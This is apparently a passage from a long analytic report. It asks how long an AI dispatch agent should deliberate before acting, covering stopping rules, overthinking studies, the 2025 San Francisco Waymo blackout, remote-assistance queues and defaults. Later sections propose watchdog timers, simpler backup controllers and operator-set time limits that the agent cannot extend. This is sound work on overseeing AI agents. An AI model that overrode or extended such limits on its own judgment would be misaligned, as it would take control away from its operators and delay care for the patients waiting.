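The program calculates an upper and a lower limit for the probability and narrows the gap between them as it runs. In a typical case on a 1980s computer, the gap halved about every 36 seconds, so it was down to 0.25 after 72 seconds. If the limits at that point are 0.5 and 0.75, the exact probability is still unknown, but it must be above 0.3, so further calculation can't change the recommendation. In sample cases, Horvitz and colleagues found that the program could reach this point well before it finished calculating.

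Delay can also raise the threshold. A ventilator does less good the later a patient in respiratory failure gets it. If the delay halves the benefit from 70 to 35, the threshold rises to 30 ÷ 65 = 0.46, and a patient with a probability of 0.4 should no longer get a treatment that would have been right at the start. Similarly, a long deliberation could change which patient should get the ambulance, as well as when it arrives.

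### Anytime algorithms

An agent can stop deliberating at the right time only if it has an answer ready by then. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagine a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The robot first sees each object when it emerges from behind a partition, and must classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot has plenty of time for some and very little for others.

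Dean and Boddy propose using what they named anytime algorithms. These can pause and resume with almost no overhead, return some answer whenever they have to stop, and return better answers the longer they run. Dean and Boddy contrast them with procedures that return nothing until a fixed time has passed and then return their full answer.

Reasoning models often behave like the second kind. DeepSeek-R1 rarely had a usable move when Wen and colleagues cut its reasoning short. Russell and Wefald suggested a shortcut for deciding when to stop, in which the agent compares acting now with acting after one more step. The shortcut gives the right result if each step helps less than the one before. But if nothing improves until the 240th second, each second before that looks worthless, so the agent never starts. It would have to compare the whole benefit of thinking with the whole delay.

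A developer could make the dispatcher more like an anytime algorithm by having it name a provisional patient after a few hundred tokens and update the choice as it keeps reasoning. A program could then read the latest choice at any moment. But the dispatcher might stick with an early choice. Some of the models Lee and colleagues tested committed to one side of a dilemma early and kept arguing for it.

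Dean and Boddy also worked out how to share thinking time between several events. The program divides its time into short slices and gives each slice to the event whose response would improve most, among those that still have time left. If returns diminish, the designer can get as close as they like to the best possible schedule by making the slices shorter. But the method assumes that the response to one event doesn't affect the others, which isn't true of ambulance calls.

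### When the dispatcher should stop

Suppose the dispatch centre has measured how quickly its agent's decisions improve on hard calls, in points of benefit to patients. (These are not the points of its urgency scale.) After *t* seconds of thought, another second improves the decision by an expected

0.5 × e^(−*t*/20) points

The first second is worth about half a point, and the gain per second falls by half roughly every 14 seconds. Delay costs 0.05 points a second for the patient who will get the ambulance, and another 0.05 for each call waiting in the queue. With *n* calls waiting, the agent should stop when

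0.5 × e^(−*t*/20) = 0.05 × (1 + *n*)

Dividing both sides by 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

*t* = 20 × ln(10 ÷ (1 + *n*))

When nobody is waiting, the best thinking time is 20 × ln 10, or about 46 seconds. In that time, the decision improves by 9.0 points and the delay takes away 2.3, for a net benefit of 6.7.

| Calls waiting | Cost of delay per second | Stop after | Net benefit of stopping then | Net benefit of thinking for 240 s |
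|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 46 s | 6.7 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 32 s | 4.8 | −14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 18 s | 2.3 | −38 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 s | 0 | −110 |

With these numbers, deliberating for the dispatcher's usual four minutes would be worse than acting at once, even with an empty queue. Deliberation can add at most 10 points, and nearly all of that gain comes in the first minute. With nine calls waiting, the agent should not deliberate at all.

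The calculation leaves out calls yet to arrive. If the agent has to fix its limit in advance and expects one call a minute, it should plan to stop after about 37 seconds instead of 46. A better method is to recalculate whenever a new call arrives. If the first new call comes after 20 seconds, the limit drops to 32 seconds. If it comes after 40, the agent should stop immediately.

Even this calculation leaves out people who call after the agent stops deliberating but before it clears the queue, who also wait longer. Counting them makes a small difference. With three calls waiting and about ten seconds of work on each, the agent should stop deliberating after about 16 seconds instead of 18.

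By the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a 46-second limit would cut the mean wait in the queue from 36 seconds to less than 2.

All these figures are invented, and the limit depends most on how fast the gain from thinking fades. If the gain faded half as fast, the limit would double to 92 seconds, while doubling the initial gain would add only 14 seconds. Doubling both the initial gain and the harm from delay would leave the limit unchanged, so a more serious emergency doesn't automatically justify more thought. Four minutes would be right only if the gain faded at about a fifth of the rate in the example.

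A dispatch centre should therefore find out how soon its agent's choices stop improving as it deliberates. It could run the agent on recorded hard calls, interrupt it at several points, and ask experienced dispatchers to compare its provisional choices without knowing which came later. This would show whether dispatchers prefer the choices the agent reaches in its second minute, though their judgement can be wrong.

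### Whether close choices matter least

Perhaps the dispatcher shouldn't deliberate over a near tie at all. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote that the more equal two options are, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. He called this Fredkin's paradox, after the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. If sending the crew to the man is worth 8 points and sending it to the woman is worth 8.1, the wrong choice loses a tenth of a point.

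That is correct if the agent knows the options are almost equal, but often it knows only that they look that way. The man's chest pain could be heartburn or a heart attack, and his claim may seem about equal to the woman's only because the agent has averaged the two possibilities.

Let *D* be the true value of sending the crew to the man minus the value of sending it to the woman. Suppose that, as far as the agent can tell, *D* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *s*. If the agent acts now, it might as well toss a coin, and neither choice is expected to beat the other. If it could learn *D* first, it would send the crew to the man whenever *D* was positive and to the woman otherwise. Compared with always choosing the woman, it would gain *D* in the first case and nothing in the second. The average gain is

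*s* ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4*s*

Two choices that look equally close can warrant very different amounts of thought. If *s* is 0.1, full knowledge is worth 0.04 points, which is less than the points lost to one second of delay. If *s* is 25, it is worth 10 points, the total available in the stopping calculation.

For a given amount of uncertainty, thinking is worth most when the options seem tied. If the man seemed ahead by one standard deviation, learning *D* would be worth only 0.08*s*, because it would rarely change the decision. At two standard deviations, it would be worth less than 0.01*s*.

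All this applies only as far as thinking can reduce the uncertainty. If deliberation leaves a standard deviation of *r*, its value is

0.4 × √(*s*² − *r*²)

Cutting the standard deviation from 25 to 20 is worth 6 points, or 60% of the value of removing all the uncertainty. Thinking that leaves the uncertainty unchanged is worth nothing. A close choice is therefore worth deliberating over when *s* is large and the agent has a way to reduce it. In the heartburn case, the best way may be to ask the man another question.

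### Objections to the rule

The rule subtracts the harm of delay from the benefit of a better decision, so both must be measured on the same scale. If urgency and fairness have no common unit, the benefit of thinking about them may have no definite size. Ruth Chang's work suggests that some choices are like this.

The stopping time is not very sensitive to the exchange rate, meaning how much a better decision is worth compared with a second of delay. If people at the centre chose rates up to four times higher or lower than the example's, their limits with nobody waiting would run from 18 to 74 seconds. Justifying four minutes would take a rate about 16,000 times higher than the example's. A centre can therefore rule out some limits without agreeing on an exact rate. If two patients' claims can't be ranked at all, further thought won't reveal which is stronger, and both patients will get worse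 in the meantime. Someone who rejects every exchange rate could still object that any particular limit is a value judgement. That seems right, and it is a reason for the people responsible for the service to set the limit.

Estimating the gain also takes time. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged that this overhead could be significant, and *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studied how to divide limited resources between planning the reasoning and doing it. Finding the best stopping rule exactly can be harder than the original problem, so researchers mostly use approximations. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) had a program learn approximate rules in advance. The rules were close to optimal on three kinds of problem, including deciding when to stop, and they remained useful in a simulated emergency even after the researchers counted the time spent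 on metareasoning. A dispatch centre could likewise calculate its time limits beforehand, so that during a call a simple program would only need to count the people waiting and look up the limit in a table.

More seriously, the agent may misjudge its own progress. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, analysed 6,023 answers from a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Words such as "wait" and "however" often introduce a recheck, and wrong answers contained twice as many of them as right answers did. This alone proves little, because hard problems could cause both the rechecking and the mistakes. But when Ding and colleagues blocked these words on a set of mathematics problems, the answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter and accuracy hardly changed.

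They also inserted one "wait" into answers that had contained none, and over the next 20 positions the model became about 100 times as likely to write the word again. Rechecking can therefore set off more rechecking without any new reason for doubt. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems had right answers, so a large model may behave differently on a dilemma.

A separate program, rather than the agent, could decide when to stop deliberating. It could prompt the agent for a provisional choice every few hundred tokens and end the deliberation when several in a row match. This might save a lot of time, since Yuan and colleagues found that models reached their final position long before they finished writing. However, the program would check only whether the choice had settled, so it could end the deliberation on a bad one.

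Finally, a limit on thinking might cut off the conscientious reasoning that people want from an agent. On the simulated farm, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to weigh morality, and it spared most of the animals it met when it reasoned first, but not when it acted without reasoning. A designer who judged the value of thinking by fuel alone would have switched the reasoning off.

The fault there would be in how gain is measured. If the designer counts the animals' lives, the agent should think longer under the same rule. Considerations that nobody thought to measure are harder to deal with. A centre could set a minimum as well as a maximum amount of thinking, so that the agent always states each patient's claim before it chooses. Using 400 tokens for this would take eight seconds at the dispatcher's speed. The evidence is mixed on whether longer moral reasoning leads to better verdicts.

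### Training models to weigh further reasoning

Several research groups have tried to build the trade-off into the model itself. De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using a reward based on Russell and Wefald's formula:

reward = increase in the log-probability of the correct answer − price per token × number of tokens

The first term measures how much more likely the model is to give the right answer after its reasoning than without it. The model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question on school science, common sense, arithmetic or logic. The researchers kept the chains that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated this five times.

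They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, whatever its length.

| Model | Method | Accuracy score | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The new method used 23% fewer tokens on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger. The gains in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The models also learned, to some extent, to adjust how much they wrote to the question, and the smaller one wrote up to 50% less on questions it could already answer without reasoning.

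*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) regards this as evidence that the theory can work in modern language models, but notes that the training improves how a model uses its existing reasoning without giving it a new ability to monitor itself. The trained model relies on a habit learned from questions where the value of another token could be calculated, and doesn't calculate that value as it writes.

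There are two obstacles to training the dispatcher this way. The reward requires a correct answer, which a choice between two patients doesn't have. The penalty per token was also fixed, whereas the dispatcher's should rise with the number of people waiting. Schneider and colleagues avoided a fixed penalty by training their model in games that continued while it thought, so the harm from a delay depended on what was happening in the game.

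*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trains a separate stopping mechanism for a model that reasons about video in repeated internal passes instead of written tokens. Before each new pass, a small added network decides whether to continue, based on how confident the model is in its leading answer, how close the runner-up is, and how much the answers have changed since the last pass. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for each extra pass. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, a correct answer after two extra passes would score 0.98 and one after five would score 0.95.

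The training scores every possible stopping point, so the network can learn to continue past a wrong answer if a later pass will correct it. An agent that looked only one step ahead would miss that later correction. But the penalty for time is so small that any correction outweighs it, so time matters only when two stopping points are equally accurate. An ambulance dispatcher would need a much higher penalty, because its patients get worse with every pass.

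Unlike a token cap, these mechanisms set the length of deliberation case by case. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to prefer this. If another step of reasoning is worth taking in some situations but not in others, the best rule must depend on the situation rather than fix the number of steps. For the dispatcher, the rule would depend on the queue as well as the state of its reasoning. A fixed cap could still be useful in case the learned rule fails.

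*Learning When to Think* (2026) analyses agents that learn by trial and error and, at each step, stop with some probability. It proves that choosing the stopping point at random can't beat always stopping at the best one, if the value of each point is fixed. It also shows that the training signal compares stopping now with what the agent would currently do if it went on. This suggests that an agent that currently wastes its extra time may learn to stop early, even if it could have learned to use that time well.

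### Low effort and overthinking in agent tasks

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Danger of Overthinking* that lowering the effort setting did not stop OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, from overthinking when it repaired faults in real software. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of getting feedback from the outside world, so even a short deliberation can count. An agent overthinks if it keeps planning without running anything, issues a string of actions without waiting to see what the first one does, or gives up because it has predicted failure.

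A language model read the record of each attempt, without being told whether the repair had worked, and scored it from 0 to 10 for overthinking. At high effort, o1 averaged 2.43 and resolved 29.1% of the issues. At low effort, it averaged 2.77 and resolved 21.0%. Cuadron and colleagues describe the low-effort score as 35% higher, but their averages differ by about 14%. The scores also varied widely between attempts, and OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge could score only its visible behaviour. The result is fair evidence that low effort didn't reduce overthinking, and weaker evidence that it increased overthinking.

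Low effort was still good value when the researchers made two or three attempts at each issue and kept the one with the lowest overthinking score. One high-effort run over all the issues cost $1,400, and one low-effort run cost $400. Two low-effort attempts per issue resolved 27.3% of the issues for $800. Three attempts resolved 30.3% for $1,200, slightly more issues than the high-effort run resolved. If the attempts run in parallel, the extra ones need not add much delay, though they use more of a shared server's capacity.

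Changing how the model used its tools made a bigger difference than changing its effort. When o1 at high effort could call tools through a built-in interface instead of writing commands as text, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and it resolved 47.7% of the issues. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface alone explains such a large improvement, since the interface helped much less on another test.

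The dispatcher's equivalent of running a test is to ring the man back and ask whether the pain has spread to his arm. If that takes 20 seconds while three other calls are waiting, the penalty is 4 points, so ringing back is worthwhile only if the answer is likely enough to change where the ambulance goes.

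## What the system should do when time runs out

If the ambulance dispatcher reaches its time limit without choosing a patient, the ambulance still either goes somewhere or stays where it is. The dispatch centre can choose that default in advance, but any default favours somebody when the choice is between the man with chest pain and the woman on her kitchen floor.

| Default action | Who gets the ambulance | What the default favours |
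|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest patient | The man | Short journeys |
| Go to whoever has waited longest | The woman | Waiting time |
| Toss a coin | Either, with equal chances | Equal chances, however urgent the cases |
| Stay where it is | Neither | The next caller, who finds a crew free |

Both patients get worse while the ambulance is parked, although staying put looks cautious because the dispatcher can't then send the crew to the wrong patient. In December 2025, hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco followed a similar default of stopping and waiting when unsure.

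### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point that day. Their software treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go and waited for a reply. These waits came from a queue of requests for remote workers, not from a language model weighing competing values.

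In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble at dark signals during the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

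According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the commission's definition counts as needing outside help. (The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars.) After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

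The remaining stops could still do a lot of harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists what the city's emergency and transit services recorded:

- A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third.
- Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes.
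- Stopped cars blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, and one of these vehicles lost 41 minutes.

These records don't show why each car had stopped, so the request backlog may not have caused every delay. The city also acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

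Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its staff now get an alert when questions about dark signals suddenly rise, and they can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

The second change makes sense because hundreds of cars were sending separate questions about a single power cut, and one message to the fleet can provide much of the information they need. But Waymo had added the checks to prevent mistakes, and neither its filing nor its public account gives the number of mistakes they caught. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much safety at intersections the company gave up to shorten the stops.

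### The case about emergencies

Critics worried mainly about what the blackout implied for a larger disaster. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman calls it a preview of an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, disputes that it was a rare case, since California often loses power. Experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo later said that its staff had received more requests than they could answer quickly. An earthquake could cause both problems at once.

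Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". If that is right, testing each car separately would not have revealed the problem. A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley and published two months before the blackout argued that regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

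Nusca (2025), in *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, asked whether robotaxis should favour traffic flow or people's safety, and how safe it is to stop if other traffic then has to go round. The delayed ambulance is a reason not to treat the two goals as separate, because emergency services need traffic to flow. Stopping a car reduces the risk to its passenger and to anyone crossing in front of it, but can increase the risk to a patient elsewhere who needs an ambulance.

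The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, applies this to the engineering standard that ranks automated cars. At level 4, a car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

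### What the city and the regulators have done

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car.

In April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to respond to first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request from local officials (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The department can also limit a company's fleet size or where it operates. It is phasing in some of the rules.

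On 4 July, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock as more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Crowds are a different problem from dark signals, so the evening did not test Waymo's blackout software. That month, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), a city supervisor proposed fines for robotaxi companies that get in the way of emergency services. A member of Congress also introduced a bill that month to set national standards.

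A state law, SB 1246, followed on 30 September and takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the most remote-assistance sessions that may run at once. If a whole fleet fails, they must immediately tell the local authorities where the cars are. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) adds that a company can be fined up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay would have exceeded that limit.

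The city had also asked the California Public Utilities Commission to give emergency planning early priority and to require companies to consult local agencies on their plans. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, instead covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports.

### Asking a person moves the queue

Remote staff have a limited capacity, just as a server does. Waymo has not published its figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose ten workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so they can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and almost every car gets an answer at once. If a blackout raises that to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes.

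A company can staff for the average day only if its cars need help at different times. In a blackout, many cars need help at once, so the staff have less time for each one.

The ambulance dispatcher could ask a human supervisor about every hard call. Suppose it takes 8 seconds to recognise a hard call and pass it on, and the supervisor takes two minutes to decide. The agent then spends 8 seconds on every call, and callers wait an average of 0.6 seconds for its attention instead of 36. The queue now forms at the supervisor's desk. With one hard call every 20 minutes, it is short:

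- Supervisor's busy share: 2 ÷ 20 = 10%
- Mean wait by the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula: (0.05 × 2²) ÷ (2 × 0.9) = 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds

On an icy morning, calls might double to two a minute and one in five might be hard:

- Supervisor's busy share: 0.4 × 2 = 80%
- Mean wait: (0.4 × 2²) ÷ (2 × 0.2) = 4 minutes

Hard cases now wait for the supervisor as long as the agent would have spent deciding them. If one call in four were hard, the supervisor would always be busy and the queue would grow without limit.

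The order in which requests are handled also affects delays. Smith suspects that the robotaxi industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and that these can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. Some Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so staff might have had to free a particular car first to release those behind it. Similarly, the supervisor might clear several cases by first deciding the one that is keeping the only available crew waiting.

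A time limit on the wait would have helped here, and Waymo's description of its cars doesn't mention one. The dispatcher could wait 30 seconds for the supervisor and then follow a default rule. Its program must also remove the expired question from the supervisor's list. Otherwise the supervisor spends two minutes on a question the dispatcher has already settled by following the rule, much as an overloaded server in a metastable failure works on requests that nobody is waiting for.

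The limit keeps patients from waiting indefinitely, but it doesn't give the supervisor more time. In a surge, most of the hard calls would be settled by default, so a centre that relies on a person for its difficult choices still needs a good default.

### A simple controller beside the slow one

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha describes a way to use a powerful controller that engineers cannot fully verify. This Simplex architecture has three parts:

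- The complex controller performs best but might fail.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can check it thoroughly.
- A monitor watches the process and switches to the simple controller before the process reaches a state from which the simple one could no longer recover.

Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler backup based on the control rules of the older 747.

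A watchdog timer can make the switch when the complex controller is late. The timer counts down, and the controller must reset it each time it finishes a decision. If the count reaches zero, the simple controller takes over. The designer has to leave it enough time to work:

latest time to switch = deadline − time the simple controller needs

Uber's test car in Tempe, which had no language model, needed to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time within its braking limits. A backup with the same limits could not have stopped the car in time if it had taken control 1.2 seconds before impact.

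For the dispatch centre, the simple controller could be a short program that sends the free crew to the patient with the highest urgency score. A 60-second watchdog timer starts when the agent begins work on the hard call. When the timer runs out, the program takes a fraction of a second to compare the man's score of 8 with the woman's 3 and assign the crew to him. By the earlier calculation, a one-minute limit would also cut the mean wait in the queue from 36 seconds to 2.4 seconds.

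The centre must make sure that a late answer from the agent can't redirect the ambulance. It also needs to run the timer and the simple program on separate equipment from the agent, because a timer on an overloaded server may be as late as the agent it monitors.

Engineers can verify only some properties, however. They can prove that a controller keeps a tank from overflowing because they can write down which water levels are safe. For the dispatch program, they could prove that it always answers within a second and never assigns one crew to two patients, but not that the man should go first. AgileThinker is also divided into a quick part and a slow one, but its quick part is a language model, so even guarantees like the first two would be hard to prove.

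### Priorities that people settle in advance

The simple program needs a rule, and people can discuss that rule for months while no patient is waiting. Medicine has long done this for disasters. When there are many casualties, many American ambulance crews use a triage method called START to sort each person in under a minute with a few checks. People who can walk wait. Someone who is breathing more than 30 times a minute gets treatment first. If someone isn't breathing even after a rescuer opens their airway, the crew moves on to the next person. That last step is a terrible choice between patients, but rescuers don't have to work it out at the scene because the rule was set in advance.

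The dispatch centre could publish its points system with a rule that the nearer patient goes first in a tie. The decision that took four minutes would then take a fraction of a second. At exactly an hour, the two patients tie, and the man gets the ambulance because he is nearer. A minute later, it would go to the woman. That may seem arbitrary, but it matters little if the weights are right.

If the weights are wrong, the error affects every patient. A rule that gives waiting too much weight, for example, delays urgent patients every time, whereas an agent that deliberates afresh may make different mistakes on different days. The rule's mistake is easier to find, though, because anyone can recalculate the decision. Another drawback of a published rule is that callers can learn it and exaggerate their symptoms.

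Rules can also become outdated. Waymo's confirmation requests suited a new and smaller fleet, and the company began to revise them only after the backlog. A centre could avoid this by deciding in advance what would trigger a review of each rule, such as a doubling in the number of calls.

Some hard decisions won't fit any published rule, and a list of priorities can't settle a conflict that its writers disagreed about and left out. But the list can settle predictable conflicts in advance, which gives the agent more time for the rest.

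### Holding actions

A holding action reduces the harm of delay while keeping the main options open. Suppose the routes to the man and the woman share a main road for the first 90 seconds. If the ambulance sets off at once, the agent can think for those 90 seconds without delaying help to either patient. At 50 tokens a second, it can write 4,500 tokens before the crew reaches the junction where the routes divide.

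The agent then has until the ambulance reaches the junction to decide. If it needs all 12,000 tokens, the ambulance will arrive two and a half minutes before the agent finishes, and the driver must either stop or take one of the roads. So a holding action gives the agent more time, but the system still needs a default. If the patients live in opposite directions, there may be no holding action available.

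The action must also be reversible for everyone it affects. Stopping was easy for Waymo to undo, since nearly all the cars later drove on by themselves, but the ambulance crew could not recover the 40 minutes it lost. Pulling over to the kerb would have left a car with the same options and harmed other traffic less, although a car in a jam may have no free kerb to reach.

Even while the ambulance drives towards the junction, the centre has to reserve it for one of the two patients, so a third caller can't have it. The centre should therefore end the reservation if somebody with a much stronger claim rings.

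### Refusing work under load

Load shedding is when a busy system turns away its less important work so that it can finish the rest in time. The dispatch centre could first pause the hospital's letter-writing assistant on the shared servers, since a discharge letter can usually wait an hour. Next, it might pass callers with minor injuries to a telephone nurse.

If calls arrive at three a minute, three times the usual rate, the agent is busy 98% of the time. The table compares two responses to this surge. Its figures come from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula and assume the surge lasts long enough for the queue to reach its average length.

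| Response | Time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 61 minutes |
| Turn away a third of calls, all of them routine | 85% | 8 minutes |
| Take every call but limit thinking to 60 seconds | 53% | 13 seconds |

With these numbers, the centre gains far more by limiting the agent's deliberation than by turning callers away, because routine calls take up so little of the agent's time. The centre should refuse callers only if that limit is not enough or if it has run out of ambulances.

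Someone must also decide which work is unimportant. If the agent reasons at length about whom to refuse, it adds to the overload, so it needs a quick test, which will sometimes misclassify a serious case as minor. People who are turned away may call again and bring the load back.

Waymo reduced its load by suspending rides at 5:55 pm, but it did so almost an hour after requests surged, and cars already on the road remained there. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm. In November 2026, the company acted earlier, agreeing to pause its San Francisco service ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

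Switching off a service harms the people who depend on it, and the harm grows as more people rely on it. After the July gridlock, Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis off the streets during major events could work in the short term but not permanently, because an emergency room technician may need a robotaxi to get to the hospital.

### Who should set the default and the time budget

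The model's developer, the service's operator or the agent itself could set the default and the time budget. The developer knows the model best, including how it behaves when a cap cuts off its reasoning. But a developer that sells the same model to a dispatch centre and a bank can't know how fast a patient gets worse in a particular city. The operator can find that out, and it is accountable to the patients.

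The best argument for letting the agent judge how long to think is that it has the most information about the case in front of it. It may notice that the woman has begun to slur her words, which a fixed time limit would not take into account.

However, an agent that spends too long on a case may be slow to notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash once noted a ten-second deadline and then rechecked the same coordinates until the deadline had passed. The agent also reads about the two patients in detail but may know the people in the queue only as a number, so it may give them less weight than the patients it is comparing.

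Fixed rules have advantages even when they fit a case badly. The centre can test them before anyone's life depends on them, and a regulator can check afterwards whether the system followed them. Other services can plan around them too. A fire crew that knows a robotaxi will pull over after 30 seconds without an answer can decide whether to wait or take another street.

Numerical rules can also be too rigid. An early version of SB 1246 required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, and local technicians who could reach any incident within ten minutes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio ignored how often cars ask for help, and that the ten-minute limit ignored distance and traffic. The objection to the ratio fits the queue calculation, which depends on the number of requests rather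 than the number of cars. The final law instead requires the vehicle department to write guidelines for the technicians' response times.

The operator could reasonably set the maximum time and the default, using the developer's data on the model, and let the agent decide how much of that time to use. The agent could act early when the answer was clear, but it could not extend its own time. A separate program could use the stopping rule to grant an extension if the queue was empty. This would still cut off some deliberations that deserved more time, and the operator would have to accept responsibility for those.

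When the agent's time runs out, the centre could accept its provisional choice if that choice has stayed the same for, say, the last 1,000 tokens, and use the published rule otherwise. Testing on recorded calls would show how often the two disagree.

People outside the operator also have a claim to be consulted. The blackout delayed ambulance patients and bus passengers who had never ordered a robotaxi. San Francisco had no control over how the cars handled uncertainty, so it asked for a say in companies' emergency plans. An ambulance service might likewise consult patients' groups and receiving hospitals.

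Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, and that distinction may matter when a person freezes under pressure and leaves an ambulance parked. It is a much weaker reason to require less justification for a default than for a choice, because the centre wrote the rule beforehand, knowing that somebody would be waiting when it took effect.

The default may also decide far more cases than its designers expect. At one call a minute, the dispatcher receives about 72 hard calls a day. If each needs four minutes and the limit is one minute, the agent will finish none of them, and a default meant for rare failures will decide all 72. If the default always favours urgency, the centre has in effect decided that waiting time never counts, even though its published values include fairness.

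The centre must therefore be able to justify the default by the same values as a deliberate decision, although it can count speed and predictability in the default's favour. It can check this by reviewing a month of calls that timed out, noting which patient lost out each time, and asking whether the people in charge would have approved the same decision if the agent had proposed it.
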